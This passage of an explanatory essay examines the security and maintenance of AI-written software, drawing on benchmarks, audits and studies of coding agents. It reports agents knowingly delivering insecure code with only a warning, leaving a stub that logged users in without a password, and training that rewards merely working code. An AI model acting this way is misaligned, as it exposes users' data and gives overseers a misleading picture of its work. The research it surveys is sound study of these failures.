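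Flaws in AI software can spread when developers copy code. In *ShadowMQ* (2025), the security company Oligo reported finding the same unsafe method of receiving data in programs from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. An attacker who could reach the affected part of a server might have been able to run commands on it. Developers had reused one another's code, in one case with a note naming the project it came from. Meta had corrected its version in 2024, so a fix was available while others were still using the unsafe method. Oligo went looking for this one flaw, and its findings don't show whether AI software is worse than other software of the same age.

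Attackers now use AI too, which makes such gaps more dangerous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Many victims had evidently left out known protections, some as simple as installing patches promptly. The agency did not say how much it would have cost them to follow good practice in full.

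The buildings that house servers also need upkeep. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre near Chicago halted trading on the futures exchange CME for about ten hours. CyrusOne's own analysis found that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which would have cost little. However, this centre served a financial exchange, and one failure there is weak evidence about the newer buildings that house AI.

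### When a deployed model goes out of date

A model can also get worse without any fault in its code or server, because the world stops resembling its training data. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Sharon Davis and colleagues (2017) built several models from American veterans' hospital admissions in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models remained good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated that risk.

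A hospital can find such drift in its own records. If a model gives each of 400 patients a 10% risk, about 40 should fall ill. If only 20 do, the probability of a shortfall that large by chance is less than one in 1,000. Drift may not explain the whole shortfall, because doctors who acted on the model's warnings may have prevented some of the illness. But the comparison takes little work, so a hospital that never makes it would have trouble passing the knowledge test.

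Many hospitals use predictive models without checking how accurate they are for their own patients. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of the American hospitals surveyed used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked one for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks. A small hospital may rely on the vendor, which does not necessarily see what happens to the patients.

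Engineers have known for years that this work would be needed. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google gave the classic account in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Technical debt is the later maintenance work that a quick software solution creates. Sculley's team argued that the learning code is a small part of a working system, and that most of the rest collects data, connects programs and monitors results. Changing one input can alter how the model uses all the others, so a repair in one place may cause trouble elsewhere. The team drew on experience at one company and did not measure how much maintenance was going undone. Anthropic's tangled training software, eleven years later, closely matches what they described.

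*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) treats monitoring after deployment as part of the safety case for uses such as vehicles and medical devices. It calls for research on recognising when a system has met conditions unlike its training data, and for closer collaboration between machine-learning specialists and safety engineers. A car that detects unfamiliar conditions still needs a safe way to stop. A hospital needs someone with the authority to switch off a failing model and a way to treat patients without it.

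## Security and upkeep of software written by AI

AI agents now write whole applications as well as running inside them. In vibe coding, a user describes what a program should do, leaves the design and code to an agent and usually checks only whether the result works. Lovable, a vibe-coding service, reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). Vibe coders often can't judge the code they get, much like clients without technical knowledge who hire a freelancer to program password storage.

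### A test with hidden attacks

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* to find out how agents handle security when nobody mentions it. They started with 150 real vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) and turned each into three tasks: filling in the functions that had contained the flaw, rewriting the whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the program. That gave 450 tasks in seven programming languages.

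Each task's specification describes what the code must do but doesn't mention security. When the agent finishes, hidden tests check that the program works and then attack it to see whether it contains the flaw. The researchers accepted a set of tests only if the original flawed code passed the first check but failed the second, and the repaired code passed both.

Six agents produced working code for 73.6–91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1%, and the other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Three of those five took about twice as many steps as Fable 5 but secured fewer tasks.

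In one task, an agent running Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that reads uploaded files in YAML, a text format for data. It wrote 207 lines of code, ran 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it used the YAML library's default loader, which lets whoever uploads a file control what kinds of object the server creates. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe loader, which took almost no extra effort.

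Wu and colleagues drew every task from code in which somebody had already made a mistake, and they favoured vulnerabilities with long, scattered fixes in large programs, so the 25.1% does not estimate how much AI-written code is secure. The original programmers would all have failed the security tests, but only because the researchers selected code that contained their flaws. A fair human score would require giving programmers the same specifications. The nearest human comparison is the password experiments, in which few freelancers and no students protected passwords without being told to.

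Agents did best on memory safety, where the defence is a local check, such as making sure that data fits the space reserved for it. They secured 34% of those tasks, but under 1% of tasks where the program had to withhold private information. When a specification didn't identify the private information, agents had to guess, because the researchers had switched off the tools that would have let them ask. Some of these failures were therefore due as much to the specification as to the code.

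Newer models do better, though their scores come from other tests. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026), the security company Endor Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra produced working, secure code for 34.1% of the test tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 for 36.9%. In the spring, the best score on the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* had been 24%. Another security company, Veracode (2026), tested 18 models on four kinds of flaw and found that the average pass rate had risen from 56% to 62%, the first marked improvement in over a year. Most of that gain came from one kind of flaw, in which a web page runs an attacker's code, but models still avoided that flaw only 18% of the time.

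Endor Labs and Veracode both sell security products, so they benefit if customers think AI-written code needs checking. The results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 25% in the test by Wu and colleagues, 20% in Endor Labs' test and 70% in Veracode's. None of these figures represents AI-written code in general, but in all three tests working code was much more common than secure code.

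### Two hundred applications on the public internet

Benchmark tasks may not be typical of real software, so Deng and colleagues studied software that people had put online. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications where an AI agent had written the first version and agents had made at least 90% of all changes. They found 9,041. Of these, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit, and the team audited a random 200.

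Four automated audits of each application produced 11,150 reports. After removing duplicates and discarding claims that a checking agent could not support, two of the researchers independently reviewed the rest and kept only flaws that both judged exploitable. This left 1,186 flaws, about six per application, two-thirds of which they rated high or critical in severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw.

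One application logged in anyone who entered a registered email address, whatever password they typed. The agent had left a note in the code to add the password check once the database had a password field, followed by "For now, just log them in," but nobody went back to it. Deng and colleagues attribute 50 flaws to forgotten tasks of this kind, 90% of them of high or critical severity. Another 658 flaws broke security rules that the user's request had probably never mentioned, such as making the server check what each visitor may see.

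The audit has no comparison group of applications written by people, and without one the 91% is hard to interpret. Secure Code Warrior, a company that teaches secure programming, cites research from Stanford University that found about 0.08 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code written only by people. The audit found 0.41. If flaws are scattered at random, even the lower rate would leave at least one in

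1 − e^(−0.08 × 8.25) ≈ 48%

of applications with 8,250 lines, about the median size in the collection. The two rates also come from different methods, and four audits followed by attempted attacks would probably find extra flaws in human code too. The comparison suggests that these applications are worse than ordinary human work, but it can't show by how much.

It is also unclear how many of the users would otherwise have hired a cheap freelancer and how many would have built nothing. An insecure hobby project may be better than none, but one application in the study belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large amount of information about its customers, who had not chosen the builder.

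### What a request for security changes

Deng and colleagues then tested whether different instructions would have prevented the flaws. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the program to its state before the mistake and asked an agent for the same feature again. They tried eight set-ups three times each per flaw, for 1,680 runs in all.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, mid-range model | 25.7% |
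| Same request, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same request, plus a security guide built into the agent's software | 11.9% |
| Same request, plus an instruction to write well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Same request, plus an instruction to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Same request, stronger model | 26.2% |
| Same request, weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code, without mentioning security, cut the rate by more than half. Telling the agent to review its own work had little effect. The detailed request made the code less secure, apparently because agents followed its technical instructions literally and used less of their own judgment. A user who knows some programming could therefore get a less secure program than one who only says what the program is for.

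The flaw came back in 434 runs. In 90 of those, about a fifth, the agent acknowledged the risk in its own record but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment in place of a fix. These 90 runs easily meet the knowledge test. In most of the failures, though, there was no sign that the agent had noticed the danger.

Halving the rate for each flaw helps less than it seems, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose an agent could independently make a serious mistake in each of six places in an application. The chance of at least one mistake is 83% at a rate of 25.7% per place, and still 50% at 11%. The experiment may also overstate how well the better set-ups performed, because the researchers checked only for the original flaw or a similar one, not for new flaws elsewhere in the program.

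### Defects that stay in the code

Security flaws are a small part of the maintenance work that AI-written code creates. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 commits, or recorded changes, that AI assistants had made in 6,299 fairly popular GitHub projects. They scanned the files before and after each change with programs that search code for suspicious patterns. About 9% of the changes introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems.

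Nearly nine-tenths of these were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. AI assistants removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they added (432,748), but they introduced about three security problems for every two they removed. Many of those security problems were risky patterns that had not been shown to let an attacker in. About one in seven of the problems the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm.

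Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the project. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers fix most problems soon or not at all, although some problems disappeared only because someone deleted the code around them. Leaving an unused variable in place may be sensible, so the 22.7%, like the repair backlog of public buildings, does not measure neglect. The study does not give a survival rate for problems that human programmers introduced.

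A smaller study, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), compared 508 files created by AI agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects during the same period. In the first month, the AI files received about half as many changes as the human files. Over the whole study, bug fixes made up 12% of the changes to AI files and 17% of those to human files, which works out to 0.36 fixes per AI file and 0.56 per human file. People made 83% of the changes to the AI files.

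Fewer repairs could mean that the AI files were better. But Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, or that some of the files may hardly be in use. Agents may also get easier files to write. We can't tell which explanation is right by counting repairs, just as we can't tell from a low maintenance bill whether a bridge is sound or its owner has stopped inspecting it.

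Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people the same maintenance task on code written with and without AI. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) published the plan for such a trial before it was run. Developers first wrote code with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned new developers to extend that code without AI. *Echoes of AI* (2025), which reported the results, found no reliable evidence that using AI to write the original code made it easier or harder to extend.

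This is the best-designed evidence on upkeep, and it counts against the view that AI assistance necessarily makes code hard to maintain. But developers were directing early assistants, and a single extension cannot show what happens after years of changes. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to have current agents redo repairs that people made before 2021 and compare the two versions over successive releases, but they have not yet published results.

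Sawada and colleagues describe a study by He and colleagues in which projects that adopted AI coding sped up sharply at first, but automated warnings later rose by 30% and the complexity of the code by 41%. The capability trap follows the same sequence. However, projects choose when to adopt AI and may do so just as they start to grow quickly, so growth may explain some of these changes.

### Cheaper repair and slower checking

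AI can also do maintenance that previously took too much labour to be practical. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a firm that verifies programs, announced that Claude had written mathematical proofs about 123 open-source libraries.

РБК-Украина's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude used fuzz tests to write proofs about software libraries. These tests, which many libraries come with, feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned them into exact statements of what should never happen, then wrote proofs covering 239 points where data enters the libraries. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude or read every line. The work also uncovered a bug that ordinary tests had missed and that took about 64 MB of input to trigger.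 The proofs cover only the stated properties, for simple programs in a simulated environment, so a library with a proof can still have other faults.

As protection gets cheaper, more omissions count as neglect. Suppose a proof would prevent an expected loss of $50,000. If the proof costs $1 million in experts' time, leaving it out is reasonable. If AI brings the cost down to $5,000, leaving it out fails the cost test, even though the software and the danger haven't changed.

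AI also helps to find bugs in software that is already in wide use. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out general rules a program should obey and then looks for inputs that break them. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which scientists and analysts use heavily, and the developers have fixed several. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with help from OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web.

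People still have to check what the AI finds or writes. According to *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026), Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes in Endor Labs' test for about $10 each, but the whole run required roughly $7,800 of human review because a reviewer can't tell which fixes are secure without reading all of them. If about 70 were secure, as the model's score roughly implies, review cost about $110 per secure fix, around eleven times the cost of producing it.

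A manager who looks only at the $10 will be tempted to skip the review. Bug reports pile up for the same reason, and Help Net Security's headline *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* describes one such backlog. Sorting that backlog by the model's own severity ratings would have put the wrong reports first. Machine-checked proofs avoid much of this bottleneck, though a person still has to decide whether the statement Claude proved is the one that matters.

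Human developers also make mistakes when they fix security flaws. On a training platform, they got a quarter of 805,663 attempted fixes wrong, according to ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed*. Exercises may be harder or easier than real repairs, but a company that relies on its own staff to catch an AI agent's mistakes should expect them to miss some.

### Why working code is so often insecure

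AI models learn to program largely from code that people wrote, which contains flaws. Security experts who examined 20 failures from each model for Wu and colleagues found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, along with its vulnerability. Agents' code was also no less secure, and sometimes more secure, when they rebuilt a large part of a program than when they filled a gap in existing code. The researchers suggest that the code around a gap leads agents to repeat the old design. But the same models often write the secure version when the request changes, so they must have learned that too, and copying can't be the whole explanation.

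Another likely cause is training that rewards code for working. If automatic tests check only function, an insecure solution that works receives the same reward as a secure one. Wu and colleagues suspect this, but outsiders cannot see how developers train their leading models.

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B. They had noticed that it was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more secure code, to plan and test effectively for hidden security risks. They trained Qwen on examples of planning, coding and testing for security. In one version, they then gave it a reward of 0.5 for code that only worked and 1 for code that was also secure. The training raised the share of working, secure solutions by 6.9 percentage points on one benchmark, and by 11.5 points for kinds of flaw not covered in training on another.

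The trained model also got up to 4.1 points better at general programming, which is evidence that security need not come at the expense of function. But another version that learned from hints about each flaw produced less working code. Training on secure examples alone did not reliably improve security. Wang and colleagues changed both what the model was taught and how it was rewarded, so their results show that training can help, but they don't prove that bad rewards caused the original problem.

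The effect of users not asking for secure code is easier to measure. Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four models, adding one sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working, without the reminder | Working and secure, without the reminder | Working and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
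| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Without the security reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked but was insecure in about 64% of tasks. Adding the reminder raised the share of tasks with secure code by 21.5 points, which closed a third of that gap. It closed about a quarter of the gap for Qwen and GLM and almost none of it for DeepSeek. Users' failure to ask for security therefore explains a substantial part of the problem for some models, but not most of it for any of them. More specific requests may do better. Secure Code Warrior found that vague instructions did little while curated sets of security rules cut measured risk by up to 70%, though it has an interest in promoting its own rules.

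The makers of coding agents could supply such rules by default, as the makers of programming frameworks could have done for passwords. Suppose a security guide adds $1 of computing to each application, and a break-in would cost the application's users a total of $1,000. The guide is worth including if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 0.1 percentage points. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that it probably would for any application that holds personal data. But buyers who can't tell which applications are more secure have little reason to pay the extra dollar, as in the market for lemons.

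Public rankings of secure code might let buyers see how secure a model's code is. Compagna's figures imply that 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were secure, compared with 42% of GPT-6 Astra's, so security improved faster than function between the two models. The lemons theory predicts this once buyers can compare products, but OpenAI may have improved security for other reasons, and two models are too few to tell.
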